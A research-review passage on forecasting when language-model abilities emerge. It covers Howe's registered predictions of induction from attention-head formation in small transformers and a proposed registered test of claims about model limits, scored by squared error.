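A claim about the limits of later models has to predict what training will produce. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of how models change during training, treats forecasting a model's properties before training finishes as the first sign of progress. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside models is retrospective. Researchers usually know when an ability appeared before they search earlier saved versions of the model for signs of it.

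They also describe a method by Snell and colleagues (2024) that forecasts abilities from models' performance rather than their mechanisms. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict from small models whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

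In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) registered forecasts in advance about induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model with this ability predicts "B" after "A B C A". Howe based the forecasts on the mechanism behind induction, which depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token and forms before the ability appears.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting point. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the head had formed. Training loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but only about 50 steps before induction appeared. Howe then applied a fixed rule to new runs, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head reached a set strength. The prediction was right in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and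 in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

The rule failed in conditions designed to defeat it. Howe created a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The head formed in all ten, so the rule wrongly predicted induction every time. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour. Changing the learning rate or batch size also altered the delay, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiple of the time the head took to form. The revised rule was right in all five runs of another registered test.

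These experiments show that a forecast based on a model's internals can pass a fair test, at least for one well-understood ability in very small models. The evidence comes from a single author, who registered the predictions only in his own public code repository. Howe also points out that most of the abilities that cause concern have no known precursor, and that a developer training one very large model has no comparable runs in which the ability is blocked.

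### A registered test of limit claims

Nobody appears to have run a test of this kind on limit claims. It could work as follows:

1. The organisers fix a list of tasks and draw a few hundred at random from those that an open model fails when it must answer without written steps.
2. One group of forecasters sees only the scores of existing models. For each failure, they estimate the probability that the next model in the family will also fail.
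3. A second group sees the same scores and an analysis of the model's internals, and makes its own estimates.
4. Both groups deposit their forecasts with an outside body before the next model's release, along with the prompts, the pass mark and the amount of elicitation allowed.
5. An independent team tests the new model and scores the forecasts.

A suitable penalty is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of failure and o is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose the first group forecasts 60% and the second 90%. If the failure persists, their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01. If it disappears, they are 0.36 and 0.81, with the second group penalized more because it was more confident. A lower average penalty for the second group would show that internal evidence improves forecasts. The analysts should also record in advance whether they think they have found a limiting mechanism,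 because those records would supply the numbers for the likelihood ratio.

The analyses would have to stay sealed until the new model had been trained and tested. Otherwise developers could use them to fix the failure, and a correct analysis would look like a wrong prediction.
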